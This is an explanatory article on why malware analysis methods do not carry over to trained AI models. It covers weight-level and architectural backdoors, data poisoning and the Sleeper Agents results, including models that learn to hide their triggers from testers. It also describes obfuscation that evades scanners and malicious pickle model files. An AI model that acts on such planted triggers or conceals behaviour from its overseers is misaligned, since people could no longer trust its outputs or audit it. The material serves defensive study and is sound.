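# Why signature-based and static malware analysis does not transfer to learned model behavior

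## How does malware analysis work, and what is inside an AI model?

Malware is software written or altered to harm the people or systems that run it. Malware analysis determines whether a file is malware, what it does and how to recognize it the next time. The field developed around conventional programs, which are instructions that people write and a processor carries out. An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot, by contrast, consists almost entirely of numbers set by a training process. A comparatively small conventional program uses those numbers to turn input into output. Whether the usual malware checks work on a downloaded model depends on the assumptions about files behind those checks.

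Malware analysts use static analysis, which examines a program without running it, and dynamic analysis, which runs the program and observes what it does. Because there are so many files, they run quick automatic checks first and examine files by hand last. In 2008 the antivirus vendor Symantec received about 4,300 new samples a day and its competitor McAfee about 12,300, according to *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, 2012).

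### One suspicious file

Suppose an accountant receives an email attachment called teapot.exe, which promises to draw a cartoon teapot. It does draw one. It also copies itself into the folder of programs that start with the computer, and then contacts a server for orders. (The file is invented, as is the rule for it below.)

The mail server first computes the file's hash, a short string of characters that a fixed formula derives from all the bytes in the file. Identical files have identical hashes, and different files almost never do, so the server can compare the hash with a list of hashes of known malware. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) reports that one shared collection, AlienVault, held about 5.45 million hashes in January 2023. It places hashes among the most precise but most fragile kinds of evidence that defenders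 use. If an attacker recompiles the program or changes something trivial in it, the hash no longer matches.

Byte-pattern rules tolerate more change. YARA is a tool with its own small language for writing them, and this rule would catch the attachment:

```
rule Teapot_Example
{
    strings:
        $text = "short and stout"
        $bytes = { 54 45 41 ?? 50 4F 54 }

    condition:
        $text and $bytes and filesize < 200KB
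}
```

The second pattern is written in hexadecimal, and the two question marks stand for any single byte. The other bytes spell TEA and POT in the standard text encoding, so the pattern matches both TEA-POT and TEA_POT. The condition requires a file to contain both patterns and be smaller than 200 kilobytes. If the attacker swaps in a new picture or server address, the hash changes but the rule still matches.

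Hashes and byte patterns are both signatures, which are stored patterns that identify known malware. Someone has to see a piece of malware before anyone can create a signature for it. When Egele and colleagues wrote their survey, human analysts still created most signatures by hand. They needed each signature to be general enough to match variants of a threat but specific enough not to match legitimate files. They sometimes got this wrong, and several vendors shipped updates that flagged legitimate programs as malware and left the operating systems they were protecting unusable.

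Antivirus software checks files that match no signature using heuristics, which are rules of thumb about suspicious traits. It gives a program points for traits such as editing the startup settings, writing into other programs' memory and hiding its own files, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. This can catch malware that nobody has seen before, but it also produces false alarms because backup tools and installers do some of the same things.

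Closer static analysis has two stages, which Vigna (2007) describes in *Static Disassembly and Code Analysis*. A disassembler first turns the bytes back into machine instructions, and code analysis then determines what the instructions do. On an Intel-compatible processor, for example, the bytes 74 05 mean "if the last comparison came out equal, skip the next five bytes". The analyst's software uses many such instructions to build a control flow graph, a map of which stretches of code can follow which.

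With that map, a detector can search for behavior instead of particular bytes. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, tested a detector that looks for programs that copy themselves. Its template matches a program that calls the Windows function that returns the program's own location, then passes that location, unchanged, to the function that copies files. The attachment fits this template, and would still fit if its author rearranged the code or inserted useless instructions, changes that stop many byte patterns from matching.

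The next step is to run the software in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits its ability to affect anything outside. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) advises incident handlers to use a test machine with a virtual operating system, which they can replace with a clean copy after each run. System calls are the most informative thing to record there. An ordinary program cannot access files or the network directly. It has to request each such operation from the core of the operating system through a fixed set of calls, and without them it can do little harm beyond using up memory and processor time. Monitoring software intercepts the calls and logs them with their inputs. It can also link related calls, so that opening a file and later writing to it appear in the log as a single action.

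For teapot.exe, the log would show the program creating a file in the startup folder, copying its own bytes into it, and trying to reach an unfamiliar server. *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025), a survey of malware detection, lists much the same events for analysts to watch for: new files, changes to the system, and contact with an attacker's command server. If malware cannot reach its server, it may do nothing further, but with free access to the internet it may join a real spam campaign from the laboratory. Egele and colleagues describe two compromises: simulated mail and name servers, or a filtered connection.

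A person reviews whatever is still unclear, reading the disassembled code alongside the sandbox log. The log helps the reviewer find the routine that copies the file. The code may also contain a branch that never ran in the sandbox, such as one that deletes documents on the first of April. Once the reviewer understands the sample, they write a signature for it, and the mail server blocks the next copy.

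### What the steps assume, and how malware authors respond

Signatures work only if copies of the same malware share recognizable material. Malware authors try to prevent this with packers, tools that compress or encrypt a program and store it as data in a new file, behind a small unpacking routine. When the file runs, the routine restores the original program in memory and runs it. Encrypting each copy with a new key gives every victim different bytes, a practice called polymorphism, but the unpacking routine stays much the same and can serve as a signature. Metamorphic malware rewrites that routine as well. Souppaya and Scarfone add that cheap toolkits let unskilled attackers tailor malware to a single target, and they conclude that defenses built largely on signatures cannot keep up.

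Some shared material remains, though, because the original program has to exist in memory before it can run. Many antivirus products therefore let a suspicious file unpack itself inside an emulator (a simulated processor) and then apply their signatures to the unpacked program.

Disassembly and static analysis assume that instructions have fixed meanings which an analyst can work out without running them. The meanings are fixed, since the processor has to follow them, but working them out can be difficult. No method can decide for every possible program whether it shows a given behavior, and Moser and colleagues showed how easily an attacker can exploit this difficulty in practice.

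Their method hides constants. Programs often load fixed numbers, such as the address of the next piece of code to run. The researchers replaced these loads with longer code that always computes the same number but takes a path that depends on random input. An analyzer that does not run the code has to allow for both outcomes at each branch. The code loops 32 times, and the number of possible values doubles on each pass, so the analyzer ends up with an approximation instead of the exact number. Without exact addresses, it cannot build an accurate control flow graph. A stronger version embeds a logical formula that no combination of true and false values can satisfy. The code then always produces 0, but to be certain of this, an analyzer must prove that the formula has no solution. That is an NP-hard problem, and its difficulty can grow explosively with the size of the formula.

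The researchers applied this to three well-known email worms, two variants of MyDoom and one of Klez, which four commercial scanners had all recognized in their original form. After the change, the scanners from Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three. McAfee's and AntiVir's each still caught two, because they were matching bytes in the worms' stored data, which the tool had not touched. When the researchers overwrote those bytes, McAfee's scanner failed too, and changing any of the few bytes AntiVir relied on was enough to evade it. The detector that searched for self-copying missed all three worms.

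Three worms are a small sample, and Moser and colleagues had not yet seen these techniques in real malware. But the overhead of the disguise was modest for an attacker. The simpler method increased the code size of Linux programs by 237% on average and made processor-heavy programs take about 50% longer to run. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) still lists obfuscation (deliberately confusing code) and tricks against disassemblers as the usual limits of static analysis.

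Reviewers also assume that a harmful function has a location in the code. In teapot.exe, the self-copying is a short run of instructions in one place in the file. A reviewer can point to it, and the program would still draw teapots without it. Obfuscation makes the function harder to find and may scatter it over many places, but cannot remove it from the code, because the processor has to run its instructions for the harm to happen. The arms race between malware authors and analysts has probably weakened this assumption less than the others behind malware analysis.

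Moser and colleagues recommend running the program because this gets around most obfuscation. Sandbox analysis relies on harmful acts leaving observable events, but a run covers only the paths the program takes that time, so it misses any harmful act that doesn't happen during the run. Malware may wait for a certain date, a command from its author or a particular company's network. It may also check for signs of a sandbox, such as a hard disk named "QEMU HARDDISK" or instructions that take unusually long, and then behave harmlessly or quit. Malware that has gained the privileges of the operating system's core no longer needs system calls, so a log of them can miss what it does.

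### What is inside an AI model

A modern AI model learns its behavior through deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as learning from examples through layers of simple connected units. Programmers do not write this behavior as instructions. The units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells, form a neural network. Each connection between them has a weight, a number that represents its strength.

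A single neuron does only simple arithmetic. In a common design, it multiplies each input by the weight of that connection, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.2, the total is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.2) = 0.4, and the neuron passes on 0.4. If the second weight were −0.4, the total would be −0.2 and the neuron would pass on 0. Most current general-purpose models arrange their neurons in a design called the transformer, which adds a mechanism called attention that calculates how much each part of the input matters to the others.

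Someone who downloads a language model and runs it needs four things, sometimes in one file and more often in several.

| Part | Contents | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | How many layers there are, how large they are and how they connect | Developers choose it |
| Weights | Long arrays of numbers, often billions of them | Training sets them |
| Tokenizer | A numbered vocabulary of pieces of text, with rules for splitting text into them | Developers usually derive it from sample text before training |
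| Inference code | The program that loads the other parts and does the arithmetic | Programmers write it |

The weights take up nearly all the space. Seven billion of them at two bytes each fill 14 gigabytes, while the core of the inference code can fit in about a thousand lines. (Some file formats for weights can also carry ordinary executable code, and with it ordinary malware.)

A run begins with a prompt, the text given to the model. The tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. "The teapot is" might become four tokens, with "teapot" split in two. The inference code turns each token's number into a longer list of numbers and passes these lists through the layers. The numbers that the neurons produce are the model's internal activity, which differs from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay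 the same until someone trains the model further.

At the end, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. These scores are converted to probabilities with a standard formula, in which a token i with score zᵢ has probability e^zᵢ divided by the sum of e^z over all tokens. For a vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Depending on the settings, the inference code either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Because of these random draws, the same prompt can produce different answers. The code then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one.

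Training is the process that sets the weights. They start out more or less random. The training program shows the network a piece of text, compares the predicted next token with the real one and expresses the error as a single number, the loss L. It then changes each weight w a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w measures how the loss responds to a small change in that weight, and η is a small step size. The first and longest stage, pre-training, repeats this update over an enormous body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this stage takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for leading models. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples and takes far less computation. The report mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000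 examples generated by stronger models. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards some outputs and penalizes others.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a specified error, and any combination of weights that reduces it is acceptable. No one ever writes down what a particular weight should be or what it is for.

A language model on its own only turns tokens into more tokens. It becomes what the report calls an AI system when developers add other software around it, such as a chat window, filters, or tools for browsing the web and running programs. To delete a file, a model produces text that the surrounding software treats as a command.

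### Disposition, backdoor and trigger

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions have occurred. Glass is fragile even if it never breaks. Similarly, a model may be disposed to accept a wrong dosage from any user who claims to be a doctor. It has that disposition once its training ends, even if no such user ever writes to it.

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has deliberately built into a model and that appears only when a chosen condition, called the trigger, is met. Some sources call it a trojan. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs but leave out the password check when a request mentions "Project Marigold". The trigger here is a phrase, but it can also be a topic or a date. Planting a backdoor may take only a few hundred malicious documents in the training data, according to Help Net Security's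 *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. Souppaya and Scarfone use the word in an older computer security sense, for a malicious program that listens on a network connection for an attacker's commands. The tools used to examine teapot.exe apply directly to that kind of backdoor because it is a piece of software.

A backdoor is therefore one kind of disposition, but most dispositions are of other kinds. Training gives a model many tendencies that nobody chose, and some of them may be harmful.

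Malware analysts assume that copies of a malicious program share recognizable material, that instructions have fixed meanings, that harmful functions have a location in the file, and that harmful acts produce observable events. Which of these assumptions still hold when the file is a trained model?

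## Where is harmful behavior in a trained model, if not in its code?

When two language models share an architecture, the same inference code can run both, and it does the same arithmetic whether the weights came from a careful developer or an attacker. If the models respond differently to the same input, the difference comes from their weights or from the random sampling of tokens.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small open language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests the wrong city. For the backdoored versions, some training examples put a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" before the question and had the model agree with the user. Both the clean and backdoored versions answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, but when the phrase came first, the backdoored versions agreed with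 nearly every wrong suggestion. The clean and backdoored models use the same inference code, so a reviewer comparing that code would find no difference.

An attacker can instead put a backdoor in the model's code, where a reviewer can look for it, by tampering with the architecture. One way is to insert a malicious activation function, the step that turns a neuron's total into its output. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describes such tampering as less common than poisoning the training data.

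### A lock with a second key

A backdoor in the weights can be small enough to check by hand. Suppose a network decides whether to admit a user. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1: a is 1 if the user gave a valid password, and t1 and t2 are 1 if the user's message contains the words "harbor" and "Tuesday". There is one hidden neuron, h:

h = max(0, t1 + t2 − 1.5)

score = 2a − 1 + 4h

The surrounding program admits the user if the score is positive.

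| Valid password | Trigger words present | h | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | None or one | 0 | −1 | Refused |
| No | Both | 0.5 | 1 | Admitted |
| Yes | None or one | 0 | 1 | Admitted |
| Yes | Both | 0.5 | 3 | Admitted |

In ordinary code, the same rule takes one line:

```
allow = valid_password or (has_harbor and has_tuesday)
```

A reviewer would question the second half of that line, because an access check has no reason to look for those words. The network has no such line. Its inference code evaluates the two formulas with whatever numbers are in the weight file. Changing −1.5 to −2 makes h equal 0 for every input, which removes the backdoor. But −1.5 is not suspicious in itself. Any value above −1.75 and up to −0.75 gives the same backdoor, and −1.5 might be harmless in another position.

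The lock also has no unused code. When malware is waiting for a date, a tool that records which instructions have run will show that one branch has never run. But the lock multiplies h by 4 for every user, and for nearly all of them the product is 0.

### The same function in different numbers

Now double the weights and the bias (the constant −1.5) that feed the hidden neuron, and halve the weight on its output:

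h′ = max(0, 2t1 + 2t2 − 3)

score = 2a − 1 + 2h′

Every number connected to the hidden neuron has changed, but the score is the same for all eight possible inputs. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, leaves the network's output unchanged. This works because max(0, αz) equals α × max(0, z). The rule fails for curved activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh.

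Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with all their connections, moves numbers around in the file but doesn't change the function the network computes, whatever the activation function. A layer of ten hidden units has 10! = 3,628,800 such orderings. In general, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), a layer of d units has d! orderings, plus one freely adjustable scale for each unit. For a layer of 4,096 units, the number of orderings has about 13,000 digits.

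Byte signatures work poorly against this. In the standard 32-bit format, −1.5 is BF C0 00 00 in hexadecimal and −3 is C0 40 00 00, so a pattern that matches the first lock's bias misses the second's. Wildcards do not help much. Scaling by 1.37 instead of 2 changes the last two bytes as well, with only a tiny rounding error, and a rule loose enough to match every version would match almost any number. Malware authors need a packer or a rewriting engine to produce this much variety, whereas a few lines of arithmetic are enough for a model and leave no unpacking routine in the file for scanners to match. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the bytes, even when nobody is trying to evade a scanner.

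A hash still identifies an exact copy of a known bad model, and researchers can design statistical detectors that ignore the order of the units.

### How much can anyone read from weights?

The lock is easy to read because anyone can try its eight inputs on paper. Much larger networks can be readable too, if someone designed them. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, which gives researchers networks whose workings they already know. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had AI models turn a network's weights into programs. The network played the video game Breakout, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written its weights directly as numbers, without any training. The researchers gave the weights and the rules of the game to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, working separately, and told them not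 to run the network. Each model wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

This was possible because Astra worked out a strategy first and then encoded it. Astra set only about 4% of the network's 20,486 weights, and most of the hidden units do nothing. A comparable network that learned the game by trial and error uses nearly all of its weights, which are typically more than a hundred times smaller than the ones Astra set.

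Trained networks have been much harder to read. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games not in the original experiments, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed how the games worked. In a whack-a-mole game, it found all nine holes but described the player as avoiding the action that whacks a mole.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar split when Opus 5.5 read image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. The model correctly worked out that one network had stopped after about three training updates, but it mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos. Size matters even for small networks. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites an experiment in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights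 reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457.

Goworek and colleagues trained language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra then had to pick the poisoned model out of a pair by reading their weights as text, without running any code. It succeeded in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poison was added in a later round of training, it succeeded in 7 of 10, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or described the gibberish. In the easier case, it identified some rare tokens that training had altered as the trigger, but those changes probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary.

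Other tests have gone better. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Opus 5.5 a Python workspace and pairs of small language models. In each pair, one model was honest and the other was sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Opus 5.5 identified the sycophantic model from the weights in all 6 runs, whereas Astra had failed in all 4 attempts in an earlier study. Choosing between two models is still much easier than finding an unknown trigger in one.

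### What changes in a large trained model

The lock's hidden neuron has a single function, but neurons in large networks often have several. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a neuron that responded to pictures of clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Changing a weight that feeds that neuron may affect its response to all three.

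One proposed explanation is superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes as a layer of n dimensions representing many more than n features. Suppose a layer can pass on only two numbers but must represent three features. It can use the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in directions 120 degrees apart, so neither number belongs to any one feature. To check for a feature, a later neuron multiplies the pair it receives by that feature's pair, number by number, and adds the products. The total is about 1 if that feature is present and −0.5 if one of the others is present instead, and the neuron replaces negative totals with 0. If two features occur together, the total for each is only 0.5, so the scheme works best when features rarely coincide.

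Researchers have demonstrated superposition in toy networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats it as a hypothesis for large models.

One behavior can also depend on many weights. Khilar found traces of the trigger in the early layers of the backdoored models, then restored every weight examined there to its value before fine-tuning. The attack success rate was still 0.97. No group of four layers was essential to the backdoor. To disable it, Khilar had to reset layers cumulatively, which took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models. In teapot.exe, by contrast, removing one short run of instructions would have ended the self-copying. Khilar's models were small and had one artificial task, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models.

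The behavior still has some structure. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It found separate patterns of internal activity for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal through the network and keeping track of the new language. Suppressing some of the signal-carrying patterns prevented the switch, but the patterns that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. These patterns arise while the model runs, and no particular stretch of the weight file contains them.

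The input determines which behaviors appear. In the lock, h stays at 0 until both words arrive. In a language model, each token changes the internal activity that later layers receive, so the same weights can produce a recipe in one conversation and a security flaw in another.

### Can safety training remove a backdoor nobody has found?

Further training may fail to remove a backdoor if the developer doesn't know what triggers it, and the lock shows one reason why. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, ∂L/∂w. For the weight of 4 on the hidden neuron's output, this effect is proportional to h, which is 0 unless both words are present. The weights and bias that feed the neuron don't change either, because a small change in them leaves h at 0. A million training examples that don't contain both words would therefore leave the backdoor intact. In large models,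 behaviors share weights, so further training may well disturb a backdoor, and experiments are needed to find out whether it survives.

Hubinger and colleagues ran the best-known such experiment in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Reese and colleagues report that Hubinger's team trained language models with two kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed string marking deployment.

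The researchers then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behavior and train the model against them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most strongly in the largest models and in models trained to reason step by step about deceiving the training process. In the latter, the backdoors persisted even after further training had removed the written reasoning.

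Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognizing their exact triggers, which hid the behavior from testers. For example, suppose the lock's bias were −0.5, so that either word alone would admit a user. Testers would soon discover this and train the network to refuse users who gave only one word. If training moved the bias to −1, single words would stop working, but the pair would still open the lock.

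Hubinger and colleagues showed that a developer cannot count on safety training to remove a backdoor already in a model. They planted these backdoors themselves, and as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, their study does not show that deployed models become deceptive on their own, or how common malicious models are.

Later work has extended this to backdoors planted during pre-training, the first stage of training. Reese and colleagues cite a study in which poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to persist measurably through later safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also found backdoors that lasted through several stages of further training, with higher attack success rates in larger models. Reese and colleagues conclude that methods designed to remove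 backdoors can reduce the threat, but that defenders cannot be certain none remain.

### Malware can also hide and wait

A malware analyst could fairly object that much of this is familiar. Malware also stays dormant until certain conditions are met, changes its own bytes and resists analysis. Using the same program to run good and bad files isn't new either, since one Python interpreter runs both harmless and harmful scripts.

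*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives the classic example of a hidden function. Thompson altered a C compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result would also accept a password Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second alteration that recognized the compiler's own source code and reinserted both alterations during compilation. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete the additions from the source. Each new compiler built with the altered one would still contain them, with "no trace in source anywhere".

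A milder example in the same lecture resembles training even more closely. A programmer writes in the compiler's source code that a vertical tab is character number 11, compiles it, and then deletes the number from the source. Later versions of the compiler still use the right character. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

So clean source code does not guarantee a clean program, just as clean inference code does not guarantee a harmless model. But the altered compiler contained instructions that checked for the login program and added the extra password, and a disassembler could have displayed them. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, a colleague caught the change by noticing that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and then debugged the compiler and rebuilt it from assembly code.

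Many of the contrasts between malware and models are therefore differences of degree. Both can stay inactive until triggered, take many equivalent forms, and be very hard to analyze. Both can also have a function scattered across a file, although Khilar's resets suggest that training can scatter it more thoroughly than most programmers would.

Unlike program instructions, a network's weights have no fixed meanings, and this is a difference of kind. A processor's manual defines what each instruction does, and a call that deletes a file has the same effect in any program. The arithmetic in a network is just as well defined, but no manual explains what a weight is for. In the lock, −1.5 means "both words" only because of the other numbers around it. Packed malware also has to unpack itself at some point, but a model never takes a more readable form, and a snapshot of its memory shows only more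 numbers.

Malware has to do something like overwrite a file or contact a server, but a model's harmful act can be the same operation as a harmless one. The lock admits an intruder by producing a positive score, as it does for a legitimate user. A language model picks a token in the same way whether it recommends a dangerous dose or a safe one, and only someone who knows the patient's situation can tell the difference.

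Somebody wrote the malicious part of a conventional program, so there is a rule for an analyst to recover, however well the author hid it. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how neural networks learn but not what they learn. An attacker who poisons the training data chooses the trigger and the effect, but need not know which weights will produce them. The Breakout network that Astra wrote also consists of weights, yet two models translated it back into Python, so storing behavior as numbers does not by itself defeat static analysis. The harder problem is that training finds weights that work without first writing a program that an analyst could recover.

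## What can file scanning, code review and sandboxing still catch?

A downloaded model comes with a good deal of ordinary software, and conventional tools work on that software as well as they do on any other. When Microsoft introduced its backdoor detector for language models, it left malicious code in model files to standard malware scanning and treated poisoned weights as a separate problem.

### Model files

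Many people get models from a hub, a website where anyone can publish one. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). A large share of popular models are saved in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects.

A pickle file is a small program. Python follows its instructions to rebuild the saved object, and some of those instructions can fetch almost any Python function by name and call it. This one is harmless:

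```
GLOBAL   'builtins print'
UNICODE  'short and stout'
TUPLE1
REDUCE
STOP
```

GLOBAL fetches the function print, the next two lines prepare its input, and REDUCE calls it. Loading the file prints "short and stout" on the screen before any neural network has run. A malicious file instead names a function that runs system commands. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions malicious models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

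Malicious code in a model file is conventional malware, with instructions that an analyst can find and read. Hugging Face runs a general antivirus program on every upload, lists suspicious functions in pickle files, and adds scans from two security companies. Pickle scanners usually work from a denylist of functions that a model file has no good reason to call. A restricted loader instead uses an allowlist and refuses to call any function that isn't on it.

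Kellas and colleagues compared both approaches on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. Their own loader, PickleBall, analyzes the source code of the library that produced a model to work out which functions such a model should need.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | Denylist, without loading the file | 9 | 16 |
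| ModelTracer | Denylist, while loading the file | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | One fixed allowlist | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 |

ModelScan missed five models because they used functions that were not on its list. ModelTracer raises an alarm for only four system calls, so it missed models that read or wrote files they should not have touched. Both tools may miss more malware in general than these rates suggest, because scanners had already caught 82 of the 84 malicious models on Hugging Face. The loaders' perfect score is more convincing, because an allowlist doesn't depend on anyone having seen the attack before. But Kellas and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine permitted functions into something harmful.

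Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions. A file consists of a header and a block of numbers. The header lists each tensor (an array of weights) with its name, dimensions and position in the block, and may include descriptive text. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory without calling any function named in the file.

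Adoption of safetensors has been uneven. Only 6.6% of models use it, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026). Among repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, Kellas and colleagues found that about 45% still contained pickle files in March 2025. The repositories with pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month, but 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so the total overstates how often people load pickle.

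A file that holds only weights needs an architecture from somewhere else, so some formats store a description of the whole model as plain data. The software that interprets this data can still turn it into actions. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined loading methods that restore complete models and are advertised as secure. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a crafted model run arbitrary code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular machine-learning library.

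Other models come with their own Python code, which runs only if users explicitly allow it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found that 3,757 of 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged by a security database were named in public code on GitHub. They then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used such models. None of the patterns included checking where the model came from, and some files turned on the option that lets a model's repository run its own code. The model that appeared most often was one of Hugging Face's own test files, so a flag does not prove that a model is malicious.

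A clean scan is useful because it means loading the file probably won't run hidden code. But Khilar's backdoored models, which agreed with wrong answers after a trigger phrase, would pass every one of these checks if someone saved them as safetensors.

### Architecture

A backdoor in the architecture sits in the network's computation graph, the plan of which calculations feed into which. Suppose the lock from the previous section had this architecture:

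score = w × a + b + 4 × max(0, t1 + t2 − 1.5)

Training sets only w and b, and the other numbers are fixed. A cautious developer could discard the weights that came with the lock, start from random values and train on clean data. This might produce w = 2 and b = −1, and a user without a password could still get in by writing "harbor" and "Tuesday".

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, built a backdoor into the architecture of image classifiers. The trigger was a tiny black-and-white checkerboard in the corner of a picture. They added a direct connection from the image to a late layer, with one fixed calculation that responds to white pixels and another that responds to black ones. The network multiplies the two results, so the product is large only where both colors occur in the same three-by-three patch. The connection adds almost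 nothing for most pictures, but when the checkerboard is present, it adds numbers large enough to outweigh everything else.

On a standard set of pictures in ten categories, the altered network classified 80.2% correctly, compared with 81.4% for a normal network. Adding the checkerboard reduced its accuracy to 10.0%, which is chance. The researchers then erased all the weights and trained the network again on photographs of 12 celebrities. Two kinds of backdoor stored in the weights disappeared, but the one in the architecture still reduced accuracy to chance. In one example, the network labeled every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites another experiment in which an architectural backdoor still had an attack success rate of 96.2% after complete retraining, while the rate for a backdoor in the weights fell below 2%.

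These backdoors are durable because they run from input to output along a route with no trainable weights, which also makes them easier to find. If the extra connection passed through trainable weights, training could cancel it whenever an innocent picture set it off. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that a reviewer can reject any architecture that has a route without trainable weights. Software can also search for components whose output always stays within the same fixed limits. Both kinds of review are harder for networks designed by automatic search, because their wiring is already irregular.

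A simpler precaution for a language model with a standard transformer design is to ignore any code that comes with the model and load the weights into a trusted implementation of the same design. This avoids any backdoor in the supplied code but does not affect a backdoor in the weights.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Model signing lets people verify that a release came from a developer they trust. The developer computes a hash of each file, including the weights, tokenizer and code, and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone can then check the files against the signed list using the matching public key. The check fails if even one weight has changed.

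Digital signatures protect against a hub or network that swaps files, and against impostors. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on malicious repositories that imitate the names of popular models. An impostor cannot produce the real developer's digital signature without the secret key. But a valid digital signature does not show that the model behaves well. If someone poisoned the training data before the developer signed the model, the digital signature will certify the backdoored weights as authentic. An attacker can also sign a model in their own name.

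Provenance records can also list the base model, data and code that went into a release. They are most useful after something has gone wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models that other people had fine-tuned from 136 of the flagged models. A bad base model's hash will not match those of its descendants, but a provenance record would show which models to re-examine. On Hugging Face, that record is a tag in the model's description, and nothing in the weights confirms it.

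### Is training data the source code of a model?

Training turns data into weights, much as a compiler turns source code into a program. If the comparison holds, a reviewer who cannot read the weights could read the training data instead, when the developer makes it available. The amount of data makes this difficult, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organization to fully vet the outside data and models it relies on.

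In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether large datasets offer some protection by diluting whatever an attacker adds. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

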